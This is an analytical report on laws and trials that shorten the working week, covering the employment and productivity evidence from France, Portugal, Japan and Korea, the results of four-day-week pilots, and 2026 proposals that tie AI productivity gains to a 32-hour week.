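Early studies found no clear effect of France's 35-hour law on the number of jobs. Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, compared workers in large and small firms and found that total employment did not change, though more people changed jobs. Chemin and Wasmer, in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, studied a region where, for historical reasons, the law reduced working hours less. Employment there did not differ significantly from the rest of France. Godechot (2016) later questioned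 the comparison in *Can We Use Alsace-Moselle for Estimating the Employment Effects*. According to *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment*, official forecasts of job gains had also assumed a larger cut in the working week than actually occurred.

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (2026), by Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, is the newest and most informative study. It uses payroll and tax records to compare firms of 22 to 48 employees, which had to switch in 2000, with firms of 10 to 18, which had two more years. By 2001 the average week had fallen two hours more in the larger firms. The gap was smaller than four hours partly because some small firms had switched early to claim the tax cuts and some larger ones had not yet switched.

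The number of jobs did not change, total hours fell by 6%, and output, measured as value added, fell by only 1%. Output per hour therefore rose by about 5%, less than the 6.4% needed to keep output level. Part of that rise came from a more skilled workforce and from the usual increase in output per hour when a firm uses fewer hours. Carry and colleagues estimate that efficiency itself improved by 2%.

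They then separated the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts, using the fact that firms with many full-timers but few low-paid workers faced the cost of the shorter week without much of the tax relief. Without the tax cuts, employment would have fallen by 4% and total hours by 9.5%. Each job the tax cuts saved cost 63% of a year's gross wage. Less-skilled workers still lost out, as managers' and professionals' jobs increased in the firms that switched while other jobs declined.

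### Portugal, Japan and South Korea

Portugal is a simpler test because its government gave employers nothing in return for the shorter week. A newly elected left-wing government passed the law in 1996, without the employers' agreement, to catch up with other European countries. The legal week fell from 44 hours to 42 and then, by 1998, to 40. The legal day stayed at eight hours, so most affected workers gained an extra half-day off each week. About half the workforce already worked 40 hours or less under collective agreements before the law passed.

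Lopes and Tondini (2022), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms whose agreements had set longer weeks with firms whose agreements had set shorter ones. Hours fell sharply in the affected firms, monthly pay did not, and employment dropped by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. Those firms kept up their sales, partly by raising prices. But after merging this work with a separate study, Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024) find that affected firms hired fewer people and produced less, though output per hour improved. Firms that had shortened the week by collective agreement before the law raised productivity with no loss of jobs or output. The firms best able to shorten the week had probably done so by agreement before the law applied to the rest.

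Two other papers on the Portuguese law are more favourable. Santos Raposo and van Ours (2010), in *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages*, found that workers whose week shortened became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, while people already under 40 hours became more likely to lose theirs. *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010) found that the law raised total employment because fewer jobs disappeared. That paper compares local labour markets instead of firms, so its estimate could include hiring elsewhere in a town that a study of affected firms would miss. The estimate could also reflect faster growth that some places would have had anyway.

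Japan shortened its week in response to foreign criticism of its trade surplus. Before the Tokyo summit of May 1986, the government adopted a 40-hour week as a goal, partly to reduce domestic production. Parliament changed the law in 1987. The legal week fell in stages from 48 hours, starting in 1988, on dates that depended on industry and workplace size, and reached 40 almost everywhere in 1997. A 1992 law allowed antitrust exemptions for employers who agreed to cut hours together, since firms that competed on quick service could hardly close early on their own.

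The average Japanese week fell from 44.7 hours in 1989 to 40.3 in 1999. *Labor Market Responses to Legal Work Hour Reduction* (Kawaguchi, Naito and Yokoyama, 2008) estimates that each hour cut from the legal week shortened the actual week by 0.14 hours. At that rate, the full eight-hour cut in the legal week would explain about 1.1 hours of the 4.3-hour fall. A recession that began in 1991 probably accounts for some of the rest. The estimate comes from comparing groups of firms whose legal limits fell at different times, so it would be too low if many firms reorganised once, ahead of the later cuts.

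When Japan cut its legal week by eight hours, monthly pay did not fall, and employers hired fewer new staff. Each hour cut lowered the hiring rate for school and university leavers by 0.1 percentage points. The rate was normally about 5%, so the full eight hours lowered it by roughly a sixth. In *Assessing the effects of reducing standard hours* (2017), Kawaguchi and colleagues found a clear fall in hours only at workplaces whose week had been between the old limit and the new one, and the change created no jobs even there.

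How closely hours follow the law seems to depend on how easily employers can use overtime. Japan required a premium of only 25% and let employers exceed the legal limit with a workplace agreement. Portugal's premium was 50% for the first hour and 75% for the second, and fewer than 3% of firms used paid overtime. But German overtime also usually cost 25% extra, and hours there followed the standard closely, so strong unions may matter as much as the overtime premium. In 2019 Japan capped overtime at 360 hours a year, which allows a total of about 47 hours a week. Kawaguchi and Ogawa (2026) found in *Can Capping Overtime Improve Worker Welfare?* that the cap reduced long hours without lowering wages.

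In South Korea, talks that began in 2000 led to a 2003 law that cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 at the same pay, ending Saturday work. The largest employers switched in 2004 and the smallest in 2011. A 2018 cap limited the total week to 52 hours, 40 standard and 12 overtime. Employers had previously been able to reach 68 by counting weekends separately. The cap covered nearly all firms by 2021. Annual hours fell by 15% between 2010 and 2025, though that includes the effect of growth in part-time work.

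*Time to Innovate*, which links shorter working hours in Korea to more innovation, cites a 2019 survey of employees on reduced-hours schemes. They most often mentioned rest (23.3%) and time with family (22.0%). Far fewer mentioned lower income (7.9%) or more intense work (4.7%).

### Why shorter weeks have created few jobs

Campaigners for work-sharing reason that if a firm with 100 people cuts the week from 39 hours to 35, it will need 111 people to cover the same 3,900 hours. This assumes that the firm will still want 3,900 hours when each one costs 11.4% more, as it does if weekly pay stays the same. If the firm raises prices it will sell less, and it may buy machinery or do without some of the work.

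When staff already work overtime, a shorter standard week can even give a firm a reason to employ fewer people for longer hours, as the economists Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel showed in 1988. Suppose someone earns €20 an hour, with a 25% premium for overtime, and works 45 hours a week. Cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 35 raises the employer's weekly cost from €925 to €950, but a 46th hour still costs €25. Hiring another person therefore becomes more expensive, but extending the existing staff's hours does not.

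The broadest test covers reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia. In *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022) followed 32 industries in 23 European countries from 1995 to 2007 and compared the industries with the most affected workers to those with the fewest. Hours per worker fell by about 1.3% more in the most affected industries. Full work-sharing would have raised employment by the same 1.3%, but employment fell by about 2.5%. That estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it rules out a 1.3% rise.

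A large cut in the legal working week can affect few workers. Italy's 1997 law cut the legal week from 48 hours to 40, twice the size of the French cut, but it affected only 18% of employees, compared with 80% in France, because union agreements had already shortened the week for most Italian workers.

Some evidence is more favorable to work-sharing. Hunt cites older studies of European manufacturing in which employment rose by 0.2% to 1% for each 1% cut in the standard week, although a study of one national trend can't separate the effect of the shorter week from that of other changes in the same year. A review by Hanbury and colleagues (2023), *Working less for more*, concludes that shorter hours slightly raise employment and improve health and family life. Lopes and Tondini cite studies that found no effect on job losses from Brazil's cut in 1988 or from an earlier Chilean cut, which gave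 firms four years to adjust. Comparisons between firms or industries would also miss people who joined the workforce because the hours suited them better.

Cutting hours at full pay probably reduces employment unless something else covers the added wage cost, as taxpayers did in France. Productivity growth could also cover it, but none of these studies includes a country where output per hour had already risen enough to do so before the law was introduced. Their pessimistic findings about jobs therefore apply less to a shorter week that follows an AI boom than to one that a government introduces to fight unemployment.

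### Reforms under way in 2026

The largest current cuts are in Latin America, where legal weeks are still above 40 hours. Colombia's 2021 law cut the week from 48 hours to 42 in four stages between July 2023 and July 2026. Chile's 2023 law lowered the limit from 45 hours to 44 in 2024 and 42 in April 2026, and the last cut, to 40, is due in 2028. In 2026 Mexico approved a cut from 48 hours to 40, at two hours a year from 2027 to 2030. According to Carry and colleagues, workers in all three countries keep their pay and employers get no payroll tax cuts. Brazil has had a 44-hour limit since 1988, and a proposal to lower it was still pending in July 2026.

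Spain's government tried and failed to cut the legal week from 40 hours to 37.5 at full pay. It reached an agreement with the two main unions, but the employers' federation would not sign. In September 2025 the conservatives, the far right and Junts, a Catalan party, defeated the bill in Congress by 178 votes to 170. Carry and colleagues point out that the bill contained no policy to offset employers' costs.

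After trials in Iceland's public sector, unions there signed contracts between 2019 and 2021 that gave about 86% of the country's workforce either shorter hours or the right to negotiate them. The guaranteed cuts were mostly between half an hour and an hour a week, with larger ones for shift workers, though news reports often described the change as a four-day week.

South Korea's government supports a four-and-a-half-day week but hasn't made it compulsory. It plans to encourage employers to adopt the shorter week and to bring average annual hours below 1,800 by 2030, according to Seoul Shinmun's *독일보다 年 63일 더 일하는 한국* (2026). The target is modest, since hours fell by 32 in 2025 alone and another 34 would be enough to meet it.

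In South Korea, AI has come up on both sides of the argument over working hours. Lee Jae Myung, now the president, said in February 2025 that productivity gains from AI should lead to shorter hours. By July 2026 his government was considering looser labour rules for its semiconductor and AI megaprojects (Yi 2026, *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash*). An exemption from the 52-hour cap was under debate, and unions feared it would become the norm. In August the labour minister said the package was not final and promised to talk to the unions (Jung 2026, *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized*). Governments and unions had given different reasons for the earlier reforms: unemployment in France and Germany, trade in Japan and convergence with Europe in Portugal.

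Other governments have also made it easier to exceed the standard working week, without raising it. In October 2025 Greece's parliament voted to let private-sector employees work up to 13 hours a day for one employer, on no more than 37 days a year. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has eased enforcement of overtime rules because of labour shortages. The legal limits remain, but critics quoted by Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, worry that employers will feel less pressure to respect them.

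### How large, how fast and who can block it

The table gives the main cuts in weekly hours since 1980. The last two columns show how much hourly pay has to rise, after inflation, to keep weekly pay the same, first in total and then per year between the law or agreement and its full effect.

| Case | Cut | First proposed | Law or agreement | Full effect | Rise in hourly pay | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
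| German metalworkers | 40 to 35 | 1978 | 1984 | 1995 | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| Japan | 48 to 40 | 1986 | 1987 | 1997 | 20.0% | 1.8% |
| Portugal | 44 to 40 | 1996 | 1996 | 1998 | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| France | 39 to 35 | 1981 | 1998 | 2002 | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| South Korea | 44 to 40 | 2000 | 2003 | 2011 | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Colombia | 48 to 42 | – | 2021 | 2026 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Chile | 45 to 40 | 2017 | 2023 | 2028 | 12.5% | 2.4% |
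| Mexico | 48 to 40 | – | 2026 | 2030 | 20.0% | 4.7% |

The median phase-in is five years. Where the first proposal has a clear date, the whole process took two to 21 years, with a median of 11. The list includes only successes, so it makes success look more likely than it is. It leaves out proposals such as Spain's 37.5-hour week and IG Metall's 32-hour week.

A long phase-in lets employers pay for the cut in hours out of raises they would have given anyway. The German and Korean schedules needed hourly pay to grow by only 1.2% a year, which ordinary productivity growth can support. French firms seem to have done this, since hourly pay at larger firms fell relative to pay at smaller ones between the announcement of the 35-hour law and its start. Mexico's schedule needs almost four times the German rate, so employers there will have to cover most of the cost some other way.

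Who can block a shorter week depends on whether it comes through an agreement or a law. German employers could refuse an agreement until a strike became more expensive than accepting one. In France and Portugal a parliamentary majority could overrule employers, but Spain's government lacked one. Small firms rarely stop a law, but they often win a delay, which was two years in France, seven in South Korea and up to nine in Japan. After a law has passed, employers can resist it by using overtime or lobbying for exemptions.

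Most modern cuts have also been made by countries catching up with the 40-hour week. Carry and colleagues list eleven national reductions since 1983, with a median of four hours. Eight of them left the standard week at 40 hours or more. Only Australia, France and Belgium went lower, and Australia and Belgium stopped at 38. Batut and colleagues found no European country that had changed its standard hours by law since 2007.

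A cut from 40 hours to 32 would be twice the size of the typical modern cut, and few countries have made any cut below 40 hours. With the usual five-year phase-in, hourly pay would have to grow by about 4.6% a year to keep weekly pay from falling. At the German pace of half an hour a year, the cut would take 16 years.

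## What the four-day-week trials found

No country has cut its standard week from 40 hours to 32, so the direct evidence on a four-day week comes from employers that have tried one. Several hundred employers, mostly small firms with office jobs, have done so in organised trials since 2022. Their staff reported less burnout and better sleep, and about nine in ten of the British and Portuguese firms kept the shorter week when the trial ended. It is much less certain that the firms kept up their output.

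### How a trial works

Most of these trials follow what organisers call the 100–80–100 model. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, a 2026 research protocol, describes it as 100% of the previous performance in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay.

The best-documented trial is the UK pilot of 2022, which involved 61 companies and charities with about 2,900 staff. Three organisations that favour shorter hours recruited them: the 4 Day Week Campaign, the non-profit 4 Day Week Global, and Autonomy, a research group that also advises employers on cutting hours. Participants had two months of workshops, coaching and advice from people who had already made the change, then six months of shorter hours from June to December (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023, *The results are in*). Employers had to keep everyone on full pay and give them a "meaningful" cut in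 hours, but could choose its size and pattern. Academics surveyed the staff at the start, middle and end, and employers supplied monthly figures on revenue, absences, resignations and new hires.

Firms made room for the day off mainly by changing how people worked together. *Making it stick* (Pignon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) revisited the firms a year later. One, a conservation charity with fewer than ten staff, had gone from 40 hours to 32 by closing on Fridays. It limited the number and length of meetings, reviewed their agendas and asked staff to write emails that led to a clear action. Clients adapted too, and far fewer called or wrote on Fridays.

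People also worked faster. In Autonomy's *Four Day Weeks in the UK* (2023), a set of data tables from the pilot, 62% of staff said their pace of work had risen and 20% said their workload had. But the score for work intensity barely changed between the before and after surveys, from 3.49 to 3.53 on a five-point scale. Perhaps the increase was small, or people's idea of a normal pace had changed. Some of the time for the day off probably came from slack that staff used to have during each working day.

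### The main trials and how far hours fell

The trials differ a good deal in size and in what they compared:

| Trial | Took part | Comparison group | Cut in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2005–06 | 17 public workplaces | 16 public workplaces | 25% planned, 20% in staff diaries |
| Iceland, 2015–20 | About 2,500 public employees | 354 employees | 40 to 35 or 36, as planned |
| UK, 2022 | 61 organisations, about 2,900 staff | None | 38.1 to 33.8, reported by staff |
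| Portugal, 2023 | 41 companies, over 1,000 staff | 14 companies | 41 to 36.5 on average |
| Six countries, 2022–24 | 141 organisations, 2,896 staff | 12 companies, 285 staff | 39 to just over 34 |

Iceland's trials cut the 40-hour week by only four or five hours, though they are widely known as trials of a four-day week. Reykjavík's city government began its trial in 2015 and the national government began one in 2017, in workplaces including offices, schools and hospitals. The union contracts that followed mostly guaranteed far smaller cuts than the trials had tested. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of shorter hours at full pay, including Iceland's trials.

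Portugal's government backed a pilot coordinated by the economist Pedro Gomes. Birkbeck's *Four-day week trial results show drop in anxiety and fatigue* reports that 21 of the 41 companies started together in June 2023. Henley Business School's *Results from Portugal's government-backed 4-day week trial released* puts the number of workers at more than 1,000.

The six-country figures come from a study by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, which covers firms in the United States, the UK, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A press release carried by Scimex, a science news service, gives the numbers of staff and organisations, and The Fiji Times' *How we think about the future* gives the hours.

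The average week did not fall by the full eight hours in any of the recent trials outside Iceland. British staff worked 4.3 fewer hours a week, about half the cut that "four-day week" suggests. Some firms chose a smaller cut from the start, and staff also worked on their day off or worked longer on the other days. Firms that supplied details a year later reported an average cut of 6.6 hours, while the staff survey found 5.0. The two figures cover different sets of firms, but part of the gap is probably work done outside the official schedule.

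Workers can also spend the time they gain on a second job. In the UK pilot, 11% of staff said they did more work in a second job and 6% said they did less.

### Burnout and sleep

The first version of Fan and Schor's study compared staff before and after the trial, with no comparison group, and *Nature Human Behaviour* rejected it in March 2024. One referee noted that people might have felt better just because time had passed. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), the researchers then surveyed staff at 12 American companies that had attended an information session about the trials but not joined one, without telling the staff why. Over six months, neither hours nor well-being improved at those companies, while both improved at the trial firms. The journal accepted the revised paper.

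A table that the researchers sent to the referees is more revealing than the headline result. It groups people in the trial firms by how much their own hours changed and gives each group's improvement relative to the comparison companies:

| Change in own weekly hours | Burnout (1–5) | Job satisfaction (0–10) | Mental health (1–5) | Physical health (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 8 or more | −0.72 | +1.39 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
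| Cut by 5 to 7 | −0.65 | +1.28 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
| Cut by 1 to 4 | −0.55 | +1.09 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| No cut, or longer hours | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.32 | +0.18 |

People whose hours fell more reported bigger improvements. But people whose week did not shorten still reported 50–60% as much improvement as those who cut eight hours or more. Some of them may have misremembered their hours. Others may have gained from having fewer meetings, or from a free Friday that they made up for with longer days. Enthusiasm for the trial and the hope of keeping the day off would produce the same pattern. The study is good evidence that people feel better when their employer joins a trial, but weaker evidence that shorter hours are the reason.

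The researchers argued, reasonably, that staff were not simply giving flattering answers, because satisfaction with time rose by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. People trying to please would probably have raised all their ratings by similar amounts. The gains had also largely lasted after 12 months, though job satisfaction slipped somewhat.

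Sweden's trial is the only one in this section that assigned workplaces at random. The government commissioned it in 2005 for 33 public workplaces, including social services, care homes and call centres. Staff in 17 of them worked a quarter fewer hours for 18 months on full pay, usually by working shorter days rather than fewer days. The state paid for extra staff, so nobody had to do the same work in less time.

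On workdays, the Swedish staff on shorter hours slept about 20 minutes longer than before, while sleep in the other workplaces did not change. They were also less stressed and less sleepy, including on their days off. The effects were small, perhaps because most people already slept well. The random assignment was imperfect because one workplace that could not find extra staff went into the comparison group, and the analysis left out people whose hours had not fallen as planned. Even so, the trial is the strongest reason to think that shorter hours themselves improve sleep.

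Researchers at the University of Münster looked for evidence beyond questionnaires in a German pilot of about 45 organisations in 2024. Some staff wore fitness trackers, which recorded a little more sleep and less stress among people on shorter hours.

Findings are less consistent for general health. Of the studies that Utzet and colleagues reviewed, all 11 that looked at work–life balance found an improvement, as did nine of 11 on mental health and seven of 12 on general health and well-being. One of the other five general-health studies followed 87 Swedish women who cared for the elderly. After a year, those who moved from seven hours a day to six did not feel clearly better than the rest, but the comparison group had only 19 women, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

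In the UK, burnout fell from 2.79 to 2.28 on a five-point scale during the pilot and stood at 2.31 a year later. Sleep problems also fell during the pilot and were still lower a year later. Just under 500 people, about a sixth of the original staff, answered all three surveys, so these results exclude anyone who had left in frustration.

### Revenue and productivity

The UK organisers did not measure productivity in a common way, because the firms collected such different data. Their best-known business result is a 35% rise in revenue, which the 4 Day Week Campaign's *4 day week UK pilot programme* misleadingly calls the "average increase reported during the programme". Revenue rose by 1.4% during the six months. The 35% compares the trial period with a similar period in earlier years, some of which the pandemic had disrupted, and fast-growing firms may be more willing to experiment.

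Both figures are based on little data. Autonomy's tables show that 23 of the 61 organisations supplied data for the first and 24 for the second. British consumer prices rose by about 4% between June and December 2022, so if the firms reported revenue without adjusting for inflation, as firms normally do, their real revenue fell slightly.

These figures allow a rough estimate of output per hour. Revenue rose by 1.4%, the number of employees fell by 1.3% and the hours that staff reported fell by 11.4%, so revenue per hour rose by about 16% (1.014 ÷ (0.987 × 0.886) ≈ 1.16), or about 11% after inflation. It would have needed to rise by nearly 13% to make up for the shorter week.

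That result looks more impressive than it should, because the three numbers come from different sets of firms and revenue is a poor measure of six months' work. An advertising agency on annual contracts would receive the same fees for a while even if its work got worse. Still, a large gain in hourly output is plausible. When France's 35-hour law cut total hours by 6% in the affected firms, which had not volunteered, output per hour rose by about 5%.

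The figures on staff turnover are somewhat better. In 29 firms, resignations fell from 2.0 per 100 employees in the earlier period to 0.8. Replacing people is expensive, and Fan and Schor's team argue that lower turnover is how restaurants and hospitals can gain from a shorter week, even though they have few meetings to cut. But part of the attraction of such a job is that few other employers offer the same hours, so a four-day week would not help any firm keep staff longer if every firm had one.

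Absences fell even more, from 2.0 to 0.7 days per employee a month in 24 firms. Some of that drop occurred because employees don't need sick leave on their day off and can schedule dentist appointments for it. The conservation charity informally expected its staff to schedule appointments that way.

Portuguese and British workers were keen to keep the new schedule. In Portugal, 85% said they would want a raise of more than 20% to return to five days. Going back from 36.5 hours to 41 would mean only 12% more work, so they wanted well above their normal hourly rate for the extra time. In the UK, 15% said no amount of money would persuade them. By contrast, payroll evidence from Washington State found that workers valued an hour of their time at only 50–60% of their wage. The trial figures may be higher partly because the Portuguese workers had chosen employers that were open to the idea, people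 often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, and the question was hypothetical.

Better evidence on output may take several years. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that the six-country study's researchers want randomised trials. The University of Salford (2026) is leading Four4All, a study with €3.1 million of EU research funding that will examine how a 32-hour week at full pay affects businesses, workers and the wider economy. Rīga Stradiņš University, which is taking part, says the study has nine partners in seven countries and calls the existing evidence "fragmented".

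### Who took part and who went back

All the recent company trials relied on volunteers. Firms that expect serious harm from a four-day week don't sign up, and those that join may already be well run or have a lot of waste to cut. Fan and Schor's team agreed with a referee that this probably makes their estimates too high. They also argued that not all the firms were enthusiasts, since many wanted to solve a hiring problem and some had managers who were deeply divided over the trial. The comparison companies are a limited check because they had also shown interest in a four-day week, were all American, and were surveyed later than most of the trial firms.

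The organisers of the UK pilot campaigned for a four-day week, and in their report they called the pilot a "resounding success". The academics who ran the staff surveys were more independent. The Boston College team told the journal that it had no financial or legal ties to 4 Day Week Global, though its members had sometimes spoken at recruitment webinars. The team contacted staff directly and did not share individual answers with employers.

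The trials consisted mainly of small firms. The UK pilot had an average of 48 staff per organisation, and of the 28 organisations in the detailed follow-up, 20 had fewer than 50 employees. Marketing and advertising was the largest industry among them. In the six-country study, about a fifth of the organisations had fewer than ten employees, based on figures in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025). Firms this small can change everyone's schedule after one meeting. Women and employees of larger companies were less likely to see their hours fall, which suggests that the average reduction would be smaller in a more typical workforce.

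A care company with several hundred staff told employees that the extra day off was "a privilege, not a right", which they could take once their work was done. Office staff took it up eagerly, but results were mixed on sites that needed a minimum number of people at all times, and some staff resented colleagues who could always take their day. The company still kept the policy and found it easier to recruit.

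Few firms have gone back, at least so far:

| Trial | Kept shorter hours | Made them permanent | Went back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, end of pilot (61 organisations) | 56 | 18 | 5 had not continued |
| UK, one year later | At least 54 | At least 31 | 5, with 2 not replying |
| Portugal, after the trial (41 companies) | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The British firms that dropped the four-day week blamed client demands or a late start, or preferred a smaller change such as a nine-day fortnight. One small consultancy dropped it despite reporting better morale and efficiency. Its clients worked five days, it struggled to treat its few staff equally, and its managers seem to have lost interest. In Portugal, the companies that returned to five days were mainly larger ones where middle managers had blocked changes to how people worked.

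Sweden's public-sector trials, by contrast, ended because the government had no plans to keep paying for the extra staff they required. In one trial, nursing-home staff worked six hours a day instead of eight for 23 months, and 72% of them rated their health as good, against 60% in the comparison group. But a nursing home needs someone on duty at all hours, so a shorter day means more employees.

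Firms with a simple rule for the day off were more likely to keep the four-day week. In the British follow-up, 95% of firms that closed for a day or staggered a full day off had made the policy permanent, compared with 60% of those with more flexible arrangements. The sample is too small to prove that the rule made the difference, but staff did say that a day off was hard to plan around if they might lose it at short notice. One part-timer who already worked four days turned down full pay because the offer did not protect the fifth day well enough.

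### What the trials can tell a forecaster

The trials show that some firms can cut about four or five hours a week without obvious harm. That is about twice the two hours and 13 minutes that the average American user of generative AI saves in a 40-hour week. The British firms managed it without much help from AI, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, when their pilot was almost over. If other firms have as much waste to cut, a lack of time savings can't be the main reason they still work 40 hours.

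Cancelling pointless meetings gives a firm only a one-time gain. In the year after the pilot, British staff's average week fell from 33.8 hours to 33.1, much less than the initial drop of 4.3 hours. Reaching an actual 32 hours or fewer would depend on continued growth in output per hour. AI could supply that growth, but the trials don't show whether firms that use AI are more likely to adopt or keep a four-day week, because none of them compared those firms with firms that don't use it.

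Adoption rates are more useful for a forecast, and they are very low. In early 2024 the 4 Day Week Campaign had accredited 152 employers in the UK, or about one in 9,000 of the country's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees. The count misses employers that never asked for accreditation, but even ten times as many would be about one in 900. Worldwide, about 375 companies had taken part in 4 Day Week Global's trials by the time the six-country study came out. Schor told MIT Sloan Management Review that the research team's whole sample since 2022 was 245 organisations and 8,700 employees, or about 36 employees per organisation.

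The British number was growing quickly from its low base, by 32% in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would take about 25 years from 2024 for a tenth of employers to have a four-day week and about 30 years for half of them:

ln(140,000/152)/ln(1.32) ≈ 25 and ln(700,000/152)/ln(1.32) ≈ 30

Growth of a third every year rarely lasts for decades, and the firms that can switch most easily usually do so first. But a law or national agreement could convert the rest much faster than persuasion.

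The number of large American establishments known to have a five-day week grew at a similar rate, about 35% a year, between 1920 and 1927. By 1927 the five-day week covered many times more workers than the four-day week does today, but it became normal only after the Depression.

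## Who proposes to turn AI gains into shorter hours, and who doubts it

Some politicians, union leaders and executives expect AI to allow a much wider cut in hours than the four-day-week trials achieved. The doubters mostly accept that AI saves time but think employers will keep that time.

### OpenAI's call for pilots

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published 13 pages of policy ideas for a world with AI more capable than people. It suggested pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. The earlier trials used the same 100–80–100 model. No employer would have to take part.

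OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. A fifth of the week costs $240 for someone on $1,200 a week, so the largest grant would cover only 16 people in a six-month pilot.

OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that critics called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Its other proposals could still affect hours more than the pilots would. According to The Next Web (2026), they include taxes on automated labour and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance. Payments from such a fund would tend to shorten hours, but the American lottery evidence suggests they would have to be large, about $25,000 a year for a worker earning $30 an hour.

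### The 32-hour bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act on 8 September 2026. Takano first proposed it in 2021, and Sanders brought a Senate version in 2024. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, Sanders argues that the financial gains from AI and robotics should go to working families, not just to billionaires and chief executives.

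The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024) would let employers keep longer weeks but make them pay overtime after fewer hours. The overtime threshold would drop to 38 hours at least six months after the bill becomes law, then to 36, 34 and 32 at yearly intervals. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change. The 2026 version works in much the same way, according to Sataua's *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (2026).

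In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, the economist Dean Baker suggests a smaller cut in hours with a higher overtime premium. Overtime would start at 34 or 36 hours, and the premium would rise from 50% to 75%. The table shows what each rule would cost an employer who kept a $30-an-hour worker on 40 hours.

| Overtime starts after | Premium | Weekly pay for 40 hours | Rise in cost |
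|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (current law) | 50% | $1,200 | – |
| 38 hours (bill, first year) | 50% | $1,230 | 2.5% |
| 36 hours (bill, second year) | 50% | $1,260 | 5% |
| 34 hours (bill, third year) | 50% | $1,290 | 7.5% |
| 32 hours (bill, from then on) | 50% | $1,320 | 10% |
| 36 hours (Baker) | 75% | $1,290 | 7.5% |
| 34 hours (Baker) | 75% | $1,335 | 11.3% |

The bill's pay guarantee would make a 40-hour week cheaper per hour than a 32-hour one for existing staff. An employer who cut this worker to 32 hours would still owe $1,200, or $37.50 an hour, while keeping the worker on 40 hours would cost $33 an hour. New recruits have no old weekly pay to protect, so an employer could hire them for 32 hours at $30 an hour. The bill might therefore act at first as a pay rise of up to 10%, and shorten the week only as staff turned over. In Japan, where the overtime premium was just 25%, cutting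 the legal week by eight hours shortened the actual week by only about an hour.

The 32-hour workweek bill would also miss many of the people whose time AI saves. The largest reported time savings are in information work, much of which is salaried. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify for overtime on the basis of their salary, down from nearly 63% in 1975, according to Mark Takano's office's *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026). Some others qualify because of their duties, but most of the workers affected by the bill would be hourly, according to *Congressman Takano Reintroduces 32 Hour Workweek Act*.

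The sponsors' best argument doesn't depend on AI. According to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Mark Takano's office, productivity has risen 93.2% since 1979 and wages 33.7%. If wages had kept up, they would now be about 44% higher, which is more than the 25% rise in hourly pay needed for a 32-hour week at full pay. But some of that gap went to better-paid employees, and some of it probably reflects different price indices for pay and output, so not every employer has that money on hand.

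Supporters also cite an estimate that within ten years AI could make a 32-hour week possible for 35 million Americans, or 28% of those in work. Sataua attributes it to a 2026 analysis by Juliet Schor, the sociologist who helped lead the six-country trial. The same numbers were already in the fact sheet Sanders issued for the 2024 *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, so they can't reflect AI's effects since then.

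The House bill went to committee on the day Takano introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026), and there has been no vote. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passes, the 32-hour threshold would not apply until mid-2030.

### What unions are asking for

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorses the bill, as do the unions for car workers, nurses, flight attendants and grocery staff. But the AFL backed a rival version of the earlier hours bill instead of the one that became the 40-hour law.

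In November 2026 the Finnish union Pro proposed a national trial of a 32-hour week at unchanged pay. The trial would last one or two years and cover about 5,000 workers from organisations that volunteered. The state would pay the fifth of their wages that employers no longer covered, which Pro estimated would cost €30–40 million a year. Finance minister Riikka Purra rejected the idea (Demokraatti, *Ammattiliitto Pro*, 2026). Pro's estimate works out at €6,000–8,000 per worker each year, or €6–8 billion per million workers. A government could afford this for a trial but would struggle to make it permanent.

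### The executives' predictions

Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, expects AI to bring a working week of three and a half or four days within a few decades. The financier Anthony Scaramucci expects a week of three or four days "in our lifetimes". *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) reports both predictions and argues against them.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has suggested the shortest week. In 2023 he said society might "eventually" get to three days. In March 2025 he told a television host that within ten years people would not be needed "for most things", and asked, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" Fortune (2025) presented this question as a prediction of a two-day week.

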